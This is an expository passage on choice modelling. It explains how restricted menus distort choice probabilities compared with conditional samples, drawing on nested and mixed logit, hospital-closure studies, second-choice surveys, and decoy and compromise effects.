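For options in different nests, the result depends on how the menu cuts the nests. Let s_k be the fraction of unrestricted choices from nest k that go to the members still on the menu. Compared with a conditional sample, the restriction shifts the log-odds of x, in nest k, against y, in nest j, by

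(1 − λ_k) ln(1/s_k) − (1 − λ_j) ln(1/s_j).

If the menu includes all or none of each nest, each s is 1 and the shift is zero. The shift is also zero if the cuts to the two nests balance. When the menu includes only part of one nest and all of the other, only the first term remains. That term always favors the split nest's remaining options, which receive the choices that would have gone to the excluded ones. The table gives the term's size in nats.

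| Fraction of the nest's choices still on the menu | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1/10 | 0.46 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.38 | 3.45 | 6.22 |

Even mild similarity produces a large shift if the menu keeps only a small fraction of the nest. With λ = 0.8, the correlation between members is only 0.36, but keeping just one of a thousand equally popular members on the menu still multiplies that member's odds by four.

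Keeping nests whole removes the distortion completely only if the nests are unrelated. Suppose the traveler's city also has a tram. When every bus stops running, most bus riders will probably switch to the tram and few to the car, because trams and buses are more like each other than like cars. The odds of tram against car will then rise, even though no nest was split. Economists model this by putting nests inside larger nests. The same rule applies at each level, so a menu that leaves out all public transport is less likely to distort the odds among the remaining options than one that leaves out only the buses.

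### Hospitals closed by disasters

Options rarely disappear while someone is recording every choice. *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) studies six cases where this happened. An earthquake closed a hospital in Santa Monica in 1994, tornadoes closed one in Georgia in 2007 and one in Oklahoma in 2013, and Superstorm Sandy closed three in New York in 2012. State records list every admission before and after the closures.

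The study measures diversion ratios, each of which is the share of a closed hospital's patients who go to a particular open hospital instead. Raval and colleagues estimated each ratio by dividing the open hospital's gain in market share by the share that the closed hospital had lost. For comparison, they fitted eight logit models to the admissions before each disaster. These models predict diversion by Luce's rule, rescaling each patient's probabilities for the hospitals that stay open. The study therefore compares conditional probabilities with actual fallback choices.

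All eight models underpredicted the large diversion ratios among the 94 studied. The shortfall grew by about 6 percentage points for every 10 points of observed diversion in the simplest model, which uses only each hospital's overall market share, and by about 4 points in the models that also account for travel time and each hospital's general appeal. When 20 percent of a closed hospital's patients went to one particular hospital, one of the better models typically predicted 15 percent.

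One of the better models underestimated the share of patients who would go to nearby hospitals. It overestimated, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, the share who would go to the "outside option", a group of small or distant hospitals. Patients who had chosen their local hospital apparently wanted a hospital nearby, and went to the next nearest one. When Raval and colleagues let patients' dislike of travel vary in ways the records do not show, the error fell by 20 to 25 percent. Such hidden differences between people can make the axiom fail even when no two options are alike.

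The disasters changed more than the menu, so not all of the remaining error is evidence about how people choose from a smaller menu. After Sandy, the models' largest error for NYU Langone, an academic medical center in Manhattan, was for Lenox Hill Hospital. One model predicted that Lenox Hill would receive 7 percent of the diverted patients, but it received 20 percent. Lenox Hill had welcomed NYU's doctors, and after the storm, doctors who regularly worked at NYU made 45 percent of their admissions there. Many other doctors from the closed New York hospitals admitted few patients or none, so their patients may have had to find a new doctor as well as a new hospital. Storm damage to patients' homes is a less likely explanation, because the errors were somewhat larger when Raval and colleagues left out the worst-hit areas.

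In the study, models that were better at predicting which hospital an individual patient would choose were not consistently better at predicting diversion. An imitator that closely fits people's unrestricted behavior may therefore still mispredict where they will go when an option disappears. *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?* (Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson, 2021) used the same closures and found that machine-learning methods predicted patients' choices better than the economists' models did, but that this advantage shrank when the set of available hospitals changed more.

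Most of the closures also removed only a small share of choices: the closed hospitals had between 9 and 18 percent of the admissions in their areas, except for the one in Georgia, which had half. If the missing option had 10 percent of all choices, an error of 13 points in where those choices go changes the distribution over the remaining options by only 1.3 points. But if people would ordinarily choose something on the menu only once in a hundred occasions, nearly all their choices from it are fallbacks, so nearly the whole 13 points would appear in the results.

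### Asking for the second choice

One can learn about substitution without waiting for a disaster by asking people what they would have done instead. Market researchers put this question to recent car buyers: which vehicle would you have bought if yours had not been available? If D(z) is the market share of vehicle z, and q(x) is the fraction of its buyers who name x as their second choice, then removing z should give

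R_S(x) = D(x) + D(z) × q(x).

Luce's axiom requires q(x) to equal D(x)/(1 − D(z)), so the survey answers test it directly. Suppose one pickup truck has 10 percent of the market, while a second pickup and a small sedan have 9 percent each. Under the axiom, 10 percent of the first pickup's buyers would name the other pickup as their second choice, and 10 percent would name the sedan. If instead 40 percent name the other pickup and 5 percent the sedan, then removing the first pickup would give the other pickup 13 percent of the market and the sedan 9.5 percent. Their shares were equal before, so the log-odds between them shift by 0.31 nats.

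A survey like this changes nothing except the option in question, which is an advantage over hospital closures. But buyers report a purchase they did not make, and they may name a vehicle they admired rather than one they would have bought. The method also covers removing only one option at a time. When a menu leaves out most of what people do, their second and third choices are usually missing too, so the survey would have to ask for much longer rankings.

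### Menus of near-duplicates

Anything a person might write has many close paraphrases, so the set of possible messages consists largely of near-duplicates. Physical movements also have near-duplicates. A driver who swerves left could have turned the wheel a tenth of a degree further without noticing the difference.

Pair queries on such actions can be very misleading. Suppose someone accepts 60 percent of the invitations they receive and declines the rest, and has 100 equally common ways of writing an acceptance but only 4 of writing a refusal. Any one acceptance then has probability 0.006 and any one refusal 0.1, so conditioning on a pair with one of each gives the acceptance a probability of 6 percent. But if asked to send one of these two messages, the person will ignore the wording and accept 60 percent of the time, a log-odds shift of 3.2 nats. An imitator that had exactly the right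 unrestricted probabilities would appear to be wrong by 54 percentage points.

Subcube queries that fix some of the words have a similar problem, because messages that share those words can differ in meaning. Suppose the tester requires a reply to begin with "Unfortunately". When people write freely, nearly all messages that begin this way are refusals. But a person who wants to come to the party and has to start with that word can write "Unfortunately for your fridge, I'll be there". The problem is smaller when the query fixes fields of a form and each field stands for a real decision, such as whether to attend or on which day.

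It is safer to build the menus around the families. The tester can first ask the person to choose between accepting and refusing in their own words, which covers every message in both families. Separate menus of only acceptances or only refusals then measure how common each wording is. Under the nested logit, the answers to each of these questions are true conditional samples, and multiplying the resulting probabilities gives the odds between any two messages. In the example, the odds of one acceptance against one refusal are (0.6 × 1/100)/(0.4 × 1/4), or 0.06, which is the correct value. A driver's steering angles could be grouped into left and right in the same way.

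Families of similar options can be hard to identify because they depend on which differences matter to the person, and an option can belong to more than one family. For example, a guest might have three possible replies to an invitation: a formal acceptance, a casual acceptance and a formal refusal. If the guest chooses by elimination by aspects, with equal weights on accepting, refusing, being formal and being casual, they send the formal acceptance 25 percent of the time and each of the others 37.5 percent. The formal acceptance is chosen less often because it shares an aspect with each of the other replies, which share none with each other. A tester who removes the refusal keeps the family of acceptances whole but also removes the only other formal reply. The formal acceptance's share of the acceptances then rises from 40 to 50 percent, a shift of 0.41 nats in log odds.

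## Differences between people and between occasions

The traveler in the bus example can also be described as having two kinds of day. On half of all days the traveler wants to drive and almost never takes a bus. On the other half the traveler wants to take a bus, chooses red and blue equally often, and almost never drives. The choices obey Luce's choice axiom on each kind of day but not over a year, because the odds of car against red bus still fall from 2:1 to even when the blue buses stop running. This description doesn't depend on the buses being alike, so the same thing can happen with any options. If people's preferences differ, or one person's preferences change from day to day, the combined choices can violate the axiom even though every person obeys it at every moment.

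The violation comes from selection. Conditioning unrestricted behavior on S keeps only the occasions when someone was inclined to do something in S, whereas restricting the menu to S makes everyone choose from it, including people who would otherwise rarely do so and people in moods that rarely lead to it.

### Two averages over the same people

A type θ is a kind of person, or a state of mind of one person, and π(θ) is its share of all occasions. Without restriction, a type takes action x with probability P_θ(x), and its action falls in S with probability P_θ(S). If every type obeys the axiom, a type offered only S takes each action x in S with probability P_θ(x|S) = P_θ(x)/P_θ(S).

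Unrestricted behavior is the average over types, so D(x) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(x) and D(S) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(S). Writing P_θ(x) as P_θ(S) P_θ(x|S) and dividing by D(S) gives the conditional sample:

D_S(x) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(S) P_θ(x|S) / D(S).

When an experimenter offers only S, every type has to choose from it, and the types keep their original shares:

R_S(x) = Σ π(θ) P_θ(x|S).

Both formulas average the same numbers, P_θ(x|S), with different weights. In R_S, a type's weight is its share of all occasions. In D_S, its weight is its share of the occasions on which the action fell in S. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

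D_S(x) − R_S(x) = Cov(P_θ(S), P_θ(x|S)) / D(S),

where the covariance is over types, weighted by π. The two probabilities of x therefore agree exactly when a type's tendency to enter S is uncorrelated with its tendency to pick x once there. For R_S and D_S to be the same distribution, this must hold for every x in S.

A group made up of different types of people obeys the axiom if all types are equally likely to choose something in S when unrestricted, or if all types have the same odds of choosing each option within S. Differences between types can also cancel out. If the six possible orders of preference among three drinks are equally common in a group, each drink gets an equal share on every menu, so the group obeys the axiom even though its members disagree.

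In the following example the differences do not cancel. Let S contain two ways of deleting a shared file at work: after making a backup (call this x), or without one. On 90 percent of occasions an employee is careful, deletes a file with probability 0.001, and makes a backup first 90 percent of the time. On the other 10 percent the employee is hasty, deletes a file with probability 0.1, and makes a backup only 20 percent of the time. Then D(S) = 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and

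D_S(x) = (0.9 × 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.0109 ≈ 0.26

R_S(x) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83.

The employee is hasty only a tenth of the time, but 92 percent of their file deletions happen then. About a quarter of the deletions on record had a backup. When the employee is told to delete a file and asked how they would do it, they choose to keep a backup 83 percent of the time. The difference between these two backup rates is 2.6 nats in log-odds. An imitator that copied the employee's ordinary behavior perfectly would therefore appear to be wrong by 57 percentage points when compared with the employee's answers.

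### Rare sets

In this example, the gap between R_S(x) and D_S(x) depends on how much more often hasty moments lead into S than careful ones do. The ratio here is 100 to 1. At 10 to 1, D_S(x) would be 0.53, and at 2 to 1 it would be 0.77, while R_S(x) would stay at 0.83. The ratio can be large when S is rare, because careful moments make up most of the employee's time and so must rarely lead into S. If they led there half the time, hasty moments could do so at most twice as often.

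The share of unrestricted behavior that the menu covers, D(S), also limits the gap. Under random utility, only the fallback choices can make R_S differ from D_S, so the two differ by at most 1 − D(S) on any event. This limit is 5 percentage points when the menu covers 95 percent of what people do, but 99 points, and so almost useless, when it covers 1 percent.

People also tend to take rare actions in unusual states, such as anger, haste or confusion after misreading a message. Suppose S contains two rude replies that a person could send to a colleague, one sarcastic and one openly insulting. The person sends most of their rude replies when angry, and then they often prefer the insult. If an experimenter allows only these two replies, the person will usually be calm when choosing and will probably pick the sarcastic one.

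Unusual knowledge has the same effect as an unusual mood. A shop assistant who could use any door but leaves by an emergency exit has usually smelled smoke or heard an alarm, and picks the exit farthest from the danger. An assistant who must choose an emergency exit on an ordinary day has no danger to avoid and may pick the one nearest the parking lot.

A set can be rare even when the chance of choosing from it varies little between people or occasions. Someone choosing a lottery number may pick one of two particular numbers only once in thousands of tries, but is probably no more likely to do so when angry than when calm, so selection changes little.

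### Mixed logit

Economists have a standard model for a population whose members each obey Luce's axiom but have different tastes. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, write the probability of choosing x from S as

P(x, S) = ∫ [e^(β·z(x)) / Σ e^(β·z(y))] dG(β),

where the sum runs over the options y on the menu. Here z(x) lists the attributes of option x, such as its price, β holds the weights that a person gives to these attributes, and G describes how the weights vary across the population. The expression in brackets is Luce's formula for one person. The integral is the formula for R_S, with G in place of the shares π(θ).

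The same mathematics applies to a single person whose state changes between choices. Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* that when one person chooses repeatedly, the components of the mixture may represent states such as intent or mood.

McFadden and Train proved that mixed logit can approximate any random utility model in which utility varies continuously with the attributes and ties have probability zero. For any tolerance, a single mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the model's on every possible menu. Their proof approximates the utilities with polynomials and then adds extreme value noise, which makes each person's choice probabilities follow Luce's formula but is too small to change many choices.

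So if everyone obeys the axiom at every moment, a tester can conclude almost nothing about the group beyond random utility, which doesn't guarantee that R_S equals D_S.

McFadden and Train acknowledge that their theorem does not show in practice how many terms a good approximation needs. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) adds an exact condition under which models of this kind can approximate any random utility model on a fixed, finite set of options. Neither result helps a tester who has seen only unrestricted behavior, because many mixtures produce the same D but imply different R_S.

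### Bounds for a menu that nobody has faced

The disagreement can be calculated exactly for three options. Suppose people choose a, b and c from the full menu with probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and a tester wants to know how often they would choose b from a menu of only b and c. Keeping only the full-menu choices of b or c gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02) = 0.80.

Random utility allows a much wider range of answers, because people choose a on 90 percent of occasions, and choosing a doesn't show whether they ranked b or c second. R_S(b) can be anywhere from 0.08, if c was always second on those occasions, to 0.98, if b always was.

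The range would stay at 0.08 to 0.98 even if the tester also learned exactly how often people choose each option from the menu of a and b and from the menu of a and c. Someone who likes a best chooses a from both menus, whichever of b and c they would take second.

The width of this range equals the probability of the excluded option, a. If the probabilities of a, b and c were instead 0.10, 0.72 and 0.18, b would still have probability 0.80 in the conditional sample, but the range would be only 0.72 to 0.82.

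Economists call the set of values consistent with the data an identified set. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, used observed choices to narrow down the possible distributions of types in a population, then worked out what those distributions imply for a new situation. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, gives a simple formula for the endpoints of the set. For the menu of b and c, the lower bound on the share choosing b is the total share of observed choices that prove a preference for b. The upper bound is 1 minus the total share that prove a preference for c. With data from the full menu alone, the formula gives 0.08 and 0.98.

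Scheid and colleagues show that if the observed choices impose r independent constraints, a population with at most r + 2 kinds of preference can produce any value in the identified set, even one near the ends. Observing the full menu of three options imposes two constraints, because the third probability follows from the other two, so four kinds of preference are enough.

Much richer data can narrow the range considerably. *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023) takes data on choices among lotteries from many menus, hides the choice probabilities of two of the lotteries, and computes bounds on the hidden probabilities. Assuming random utility made these bounds far narrower than simple accounting did, especially on large menus. Someone testing an imitator will seldom have data from so many menus, and the point of restricting people's options was to need less data.

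### Observing and intervening

The difference between D_S and R_S is an example of the difference between observing and intervening. Patients who choose to take a drug may recover more often than others because healthier patients choose it, so their recovery rate does not show what would happen if a doctor gave the drug to everyone. Here the menu is the treatment, and people in a conditional sample have in effect assigned themselves to S by wanting something in it.

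Wang studies this problem when companies choose the menus. A food-delivery platform lists a sushi restaurant and a pizzeria, and half of its customers prefer each. The platform then adds an expensive sushi restaurant that nobody orders from, and shows it to 90 percent of the sushi lovers but only 10 percent of the pizza lovers. The original sushi restaurant gets 10 percent of orders from the shorter menu and 90 percent of orders from the longer one. The new restaurant didn't change any orders, but the difference makes it look as if it attracted customers to the original one. If everyone saw the same menu, the original sushi restaurant would get half the orders with either menu.

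Wang distinguishes the share of people with a given menu who choose an option from the share who would choose it if everyone had that menu. If we count people as "having" the menu S whenever their unrestricted action falls in S, the first share is D_S and the second is R_S. Wang also proves that when the menus people get can depend on their preferences, people with consistent preferences can produce any pattern of observed choices.

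In *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice*, Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson (2021) looked for this kind of selection in surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work or to the shops. Each respondent's menu was the set of travel modes available to them. The data violate regularity, which could not happen if each person obeyed Luce's axiom and menus were unrelated to tastes. Models in which options affect one another's appeal fitted significantly better than plain logit. But once the models included respondents' characteristics, adding these menu effects no longer improved the fit significantly. The likelier explanation is therefore that people with different tastes had different modes available.

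In Expedia hotel bookings, by contrast, Tomlinson and colleagues found that menu effects remained significant after they controlled for differences between searches or customers, so selection cannot explain all of the effects. Corrêa, Sankagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models*, asked people in online surveys which of several foods was most similar to a target food. The answers violated IIA, and the violations were nearly as strong on randomly generated menus as on menus designed to provoke them. A separate test found that the respondents behaved like a single homogeneous population, so Corrêa and colleagues attributed the violations to the menus. This is good evidence against differences between people as the explanation, but weaker evidence against differences between occasions. If everyone compares foods by taste on some questions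 and by appearance on others, the population could look homogeneous and still violate IIA.

How an experimenter takes an option away also affects whose choices the results reflect. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, study where a product's customers go when they leave it. They express the average rate of switching to a given substitute as a weighted average of each customer's own probability of switching to it. Only the weights depend on what drives customers away. A small price increase drives away mainly those who are sensitive to price, while removing the product forces all of its buyers to leave. In a model fitted to car sales, data on second choices, which correspond to removing the product, understated switching to the outside option by about 30 percent compared with small price changes. An experimenter who charged people a small fee for choosing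 outside S would likewise give more weight to those with the weakest reasons to stay outside it, and would get yet another distribution.

### Variation within one person

Statistical work on differences in taste usually lets tastes vary between people but holds them fixed across one person's choices, according to *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models* (2019). *Context-aware Bayesian Mixed Multinomial Logit Model* (2022) reports evidence that most of the variation is between people. Allowing one person's tastes to vary between choices can improve the fit further, although one study that paper cites found only a minor gain.

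If adding states to a model improves its fit only slightly, that is weak evidence that the states don't matter for rare sets. These models are scored on how well they predict all choices, so a state that occupies 2 percent of a person's time hardly affects the score, even though it may account for nearly everything the person does in S.

Experiments on perception show how this might happen. People and animals make some errors even when the evidence is perfectly clear, and *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* describes one common explanation, that attention occasionally fails and the subject guesses. Suppose someone is shown a clear 7 and asked to name the digit. On 98 percent of trials they pay attention and almost always answer correctly, but they say "1" with probability 0.00095 and "4" with probability 0.00005. On the other 2 percent they guess evenly among the ten digits.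 Four fifths of their "1" and "4" answers then come from lapses, so "1" makes up only 59 percent of those answers. If "1" and "4" are the only answers allowed, they say "1" 94 percent of the time.

Newer models replace isolated lapses with lasting states. In an experiment described by the Simons Foundation (2022), people judged whether a group of moving dots was more or less coherent than the one before. Models with two or three states explained their answers better than the classical lapse model. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that mice switched between several performance states while sorting sounds or images. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes the usual model, in which each state has its own rule for weighing the evidence and other factors, such as recent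 choices and rewards. These states correspond to the types θ in the formulas.

These experiments show that one person's choice rule can change within a session. They do not compare restricted choices with samples of unrestricted behavior conditioned on the menu, so they do not measure how much the two differ for ordinary human actions. Measuring this would require a long record of what a person does freely, and restricted choices from the same person in all the same states.

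The second requirement is easy to miss because states can last for tens or hundreds of trials. A tester might collect 250 restricted choices from the employee in one sitting and treat them as independent draws. About 90 percent of the answers would include a backup if the employee was careful throughout, and about 20 percent would if the employee was hasty. Neither figure estimates R_S(x), which is 0.83. To estimate it, the tester must sample careful and hasty moments in their usual proportions. To recover the 0.26 found in the records, the tester would still have to reweight those answers by how often each state leads to a deletion, or else ask when the employee was about to delete something.

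## Decoy and compromise effects

Similar options and changing moods can make restricted choices differ from conditional samples even when people always choose the available option they like best at that moment. Such people still obey regularity, the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. Decoy experiments show that people sometimes break this rule. An option that almost nobody wants can change how much people like the others, so removing it can change how people choose among the remaining options.

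### Targets, competitors and decoys

A shopper is choosing between two six-packs of beer. The first costs $2.60 and has a quality rating of 70, and the second costs $1.80 and has a rating of 50, so the shopper has to trade quality against price. The store then adds a third six-pack that costs $1.80 and has a rating of 40. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both attributes and better on at least one. The second beer dominates the third, because it costs the same and has a higher rating, but the first beer does not, because it costs more.

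The third beer is a decoy, the second is its target, and the first is the competitor. The attraction effect, or decoy effect, is an increase in the odds of choosing the target over the competitor when the decoy is added to the menu. The compromise effect involves options spaced along a line from the upper left of the chart to the lower right, so that none dominates another. When a new option is added beyond one end of a pair, the nearer member becomes the middle option, and its odds of being chosen over the other member rise.

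Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) discovered the decoy effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*. They had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, camera film and television sets, with each option described by two numbers. In 18 of 24 comparisons, an option had a larger share with its decoy on the menu than with no decoy. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, a shift of 0.37 nats from even odds. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 percent. Only about 2 percent of choices went to the decoys.

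Luce noted in his 1977 review that regularity was the only general rule about choice probabilities that no experiment had refuted. Theorists had thought of exceptions, such as a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu, and so becomes willing to order a dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. But these exceptions relied on a special rule about the menu that the decoys did not need. Huber and colleagues also pointed out that if nobody takes the decoy, any change in the other two shares breaks regularity, since one of them must have risen. Their result was informative because they had predicted which one would rise.

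The decoy effect can also push the gap between R_S and D_S above 1 − D(S), the limit that holds under random utility. If S contains the target and the competitor, and 2 percent of choices go to the decoy, the limit is 2 percentage points. The average shift was more than four times that. A menu that covers nearly everything people do can therefore still give the wrong probabilities.

### The middle option

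Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, predicted the compromise effect and then found it among 372 students. Across five kinds of product, an option's share was on average 17.5 points larger when it was in the middle. In one test, the extra option was listed but out of stock. Without it, 57 percent of students chose a battery that lasts 12 hours with a 2 percent chance of corrosion over one that lasts 14 hours with a 4 percent chance. The 12-hour battery's share rose to 66 percent when the list also showed a 10-hour battery with no risk, and fell to 40 percent when the list instead showed a 16-hour battery with a 6 percent risk.

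*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) reports 22 experiments on how the menu affects choice. In one, participants saw pictures and descriptions of Minolta cameras from a store catalog. One group chose between a basic model at $169.99 and a better one at $239.99, and split evenly. A second group could also choose a top model at $469.99. In this group, 22 percent chose the basic camera, 57 percent the middle one and 21 percent the top one.

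If we treat choices from the menu of three as unrestricted behavior and let S be the two cheaper cameras, the middle camera's share is 57/(57 + 22), or 72 percent, under D_S and 50 percent under the observed R_S. The table makes the same comparison for three more of their experiments and shows the range that random utility allows.

| Shares on the menu of three | Option removed | Share implied by conditioning | Range under random utility | Share observed | Log-odds shift |
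|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic camera 22%, middle 57%, top 21% | Top camera | Middle camera, 72% | 57–78% | 50% | 0.95 |
| Emerson microwave 27%, Panasonic on sale 60%, costlier Panasonic 13% | Costlier Panasonic | Panasonic on sale, 69% | 60–73% | 43% | 1.08 |
| $6 in cash 52%, Cross pen 46%, unattractive pen 2% | Unattractive pen | Cross pen, 47% | 46–48% | 36% | 0.45 |
| Cheap cassette player 9%, middle 48%, top 43% | Middle player | Cheap player, 17% | 9–57% | 51% | 1.60 |

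Similarity between the cameras would produce the opposite result. People who want the top camera would presumably settle for the next best, and if they all did, the middle camera would get 78 percent of choices once the top one was removed. The effect reappeared when participants looked over five cameras before choosing, so it wasn't simply a result of people learning about the market from the top camera.

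The evidence against random utility is weaker than the evidence against Luce's axiom. With about 110 people in each camera group, the difference between 72 and 50 percent is statistically clear, but the difference between 57 and 50 percent could be chance. The microwave result is a little stronger, and the pen result is only suggestive. The cassette players have the largest shift in the table, but random utility could explain it if most people who wanted the middle player would choose the cheap one when the middle one wasn't available.

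### Reasons and comparisons

Simonson explains these effects by arguing that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can defend. Someone torn between two beers may not know how much quality is worth, but can see that the target beats the decoy, and this argument holds whatever anyone's tastes are. A middle option appeals instead as a safe choice that does reasonably well on both attributes.

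To test this, Simonson told half the students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask them to justify them. The decoy effect was stronger in this group, though it also appeared among students who expected complete confidentiality. The compromise effect grew by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. In another study, students thought aloud while choosing. Those who picked a middle option usually gave its position as their reason, saying things like "I'll take the middle alternative". They also tended to talk longer and say more often that the decision was hard, which fits the idea that people use such reasons when their preferences don't determine a choice.

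In other explanations, people judge options by comparing them with one another. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, describe a simple version in which options are compared in pairs and the better one in each pair gets a point. The target and the competitor tie, because each is better on one attribute, and so do the competitor and the decoy. The target beats the decoy, so it wins by one point to none. If the competitor also beat the decoy, it would have one point too, and the decoy would make no difference. This account predicts that a decoy works only if it loses clearly to one option and not to the other.

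People may also compare how much of one attribute they must give up to get more of another, which Simonson and Tversky call tradeoff contrast. Suppose three cars get 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the first to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second car looks like a bargain.

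For the compromise effect, they propose that a disadvantage counts for more than an advantage of the same size. Suppose three cameras are one step apart in both price and quality, and each camera gets 1 point for every step by which it is better than another and −2 for every step by which it is worse. Between two neighboring cameras alone, each has one advantage and one disadvantage, so they tie at −1. With all three on the menu, the middle camera scores −1 against each of the others, for a total of −2. Each extreme scores −1 against the middle camera and −2 against the opposite extreme, for a total of −3, so the middle camera wins. In many experiments that set quality against price, people seemed to avoid the lowest quality but not the highest price, which would explain why the cheap cassette player did so badly on the menu of three.

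When Huber and colleagues made the decoy even worse, for example by lowering a beer's rating from 40 to 30, the target's gain stayed at about 13 points. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the decoy stretches the range of an attribute and so makes the competitor's lead on that attribute look smaller. If that were right, a worse decoy should increase the target's gain.

### Numbers, pictures and movies

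Most early experiments on decoys described every attribute with a number. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, doubted that the effect occurs in more natural settings, and ran 19 studies in which not every attribute was given as a number. Participants chose between hotel rooms in photographs, between pieces of fruit, or between drinks they had sampled, with decoys such as a moldy orange or a half-strength grape Kool-Aid. Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect in any of the studies. In some, the decoy lowered the share of the option it resembled, which they call a repulsion effect. In the clearest case, adding a bottled water named Duck Fart cut the share of the similar Volvic from 70 to 52 percent.

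Frederick and colleagues also varied how they displayed the probabilities while keeping the options the same. People could choose a 73 percent chance of $12 or a 28 percent chance of $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28 percent chance of $30. When the probabilities appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 percent. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 34 percent without the decoy and 35 percent with it. Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce five earlier studies that had found the decoy effect with more lifelike options, including two by Simonson and Tversky.

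*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that Yang and Lynn independently reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Pictures and verbal descriptions did not produce the attraction effect in Yang and Lynn's experiments, which included a choice between Coca-Cola and Sprite.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in the same year that decoys work only under certain conditions, which Rath and colleagues summarize. People must not already strongly prefer either the target or the competitor, or differ greatly in how they weigh the attributes. They must easily see that the target dominates the decoy, and must not find the decoy either appealing or repellent. A moldy orange arguably fails the last condition, since it could put people off oranges altogether. But Rath and colleagues report that Trendl and co-authors met all these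 conditions in 2021 with choices among movies, and still found an effect of precisely zero.

Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, explain many of the conflicting results by distinguishing visual attributes that are quantities, such as the size of a bottle, from those that are qualities, such as the color of a scarf. In their first experiment with quantities, people imagined buying olive oil and saw only photographs of the bottles. A big, full bottle got 42.5 percent of choices against a small, full one. When the menu also included a big bottle with less oil, the big, full bottle got 69.9 percent, a shift of 1.1 nats. Similar effects appeared with seats in an auditorium, games of chance and photo prints.

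The effect reversed with qualities. Adding a badly spaced version of a logo cut the share of the well-spaced original from 55 to 46 percent, and adding a distorted arrow sign cut the share of its regular counterpart from 40.3 to 31.5 percent. Almost nobody chose these decoys, so the targets didn't lose their share to them. The reversal appeared in all three of Brendl and colleagues' experiments with qualities, at about 0.4 nats each time. They suggest that people put the target and the decoy in one category and count the decoy's flaws against the target, but they did not test this explanation.

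Hasan and colleagues varied how the options appeared on the screen in an experiment with 2,293 people, who chose among six kinds of product. They found a significant attraction effect in 23 of 24 display conditions, and on average people chose the target about 1.5 times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers. Brendl's distinction would predict that bar graphs still produce an effect, since the length of a bar is a quantity. The effect was also weaker when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. The average of 1.5 may be too high for products in general, because three of the six came from an earlier study where they had shown strong effects. The three new products showed a significant effect in only 11 of the 24 conditions, though each of these tests included fewer choices.

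In 2018 Spektor and co-authors found a reversal even with quantities, when people compared shapes arranged in a triangle. Rath and colleagues think the decoys in such experiments were not proper decoys, because anyone judging by area would see that they were worse than both other options. For example, a rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high has the same area as one 5 wide and 10 high, 50, but a decoy 10 wide and 4 high has an area of only 40. When Rath and colleagues repeated the triangular arrangement with rectangles, the decoy had no overall effect. The usual attraction effect appeared with star shapes that made the decoy clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor.

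Decoys therefore change choices when people can compare quantities and see that only one option dominates the decoy. A shift of around 0.4 nats seems typical, and some shifts are more than twice as large. When options differ in kind, decoys are more likely to have no effect or a modest one in the opposite direction.

### Removing options instead of adding one

Nearly all of these experiments compare a menu of two options with a menu of three to see what effect the third has. A tester who restricts someone's choices starts with everything the person might do and removes most of it. If the unrestricted options include a decoy, the person's unrestricted behavior, D, already reflects the decoy's boost to its target. Conditioning D on a menu without the decoy keeps that boost, because it leaves the relative odds of the remaining options unchanged, but the boost disappears when the person actually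 chooses from that menu.

Huber and colleagues came closest to testing removal directly when they had 93 of their students choose again without the decoys, two weeks after the first session. The target's share fell from 56 to 53 percent. This drop is much smaller than the 9.2-point difference between groups, perhaps because students remembered and repeated their earlier choices. A tester who asks the same person about a large menu and then a small one may likewise underestimate the difference.

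In ordinary life most options have inferior versions, so restricting a menu usually removes decoys for both of the options being compared. In Simonson's experiment, a $1.90 beer had a 31 percent share against a better beer at $2.80. Its share was 43 percent when the menu included a decoy for it, and 19 percent when the menu included a decoy for the better beer. With both decoys present, the two effects might roughly cancel, and removing both would then change little. This is only a guess, because these experiments did not include such a menu, but it suggests that the net effect of a restriction depends on how unevenly the removed decoys had raised the shares of the remaining options.

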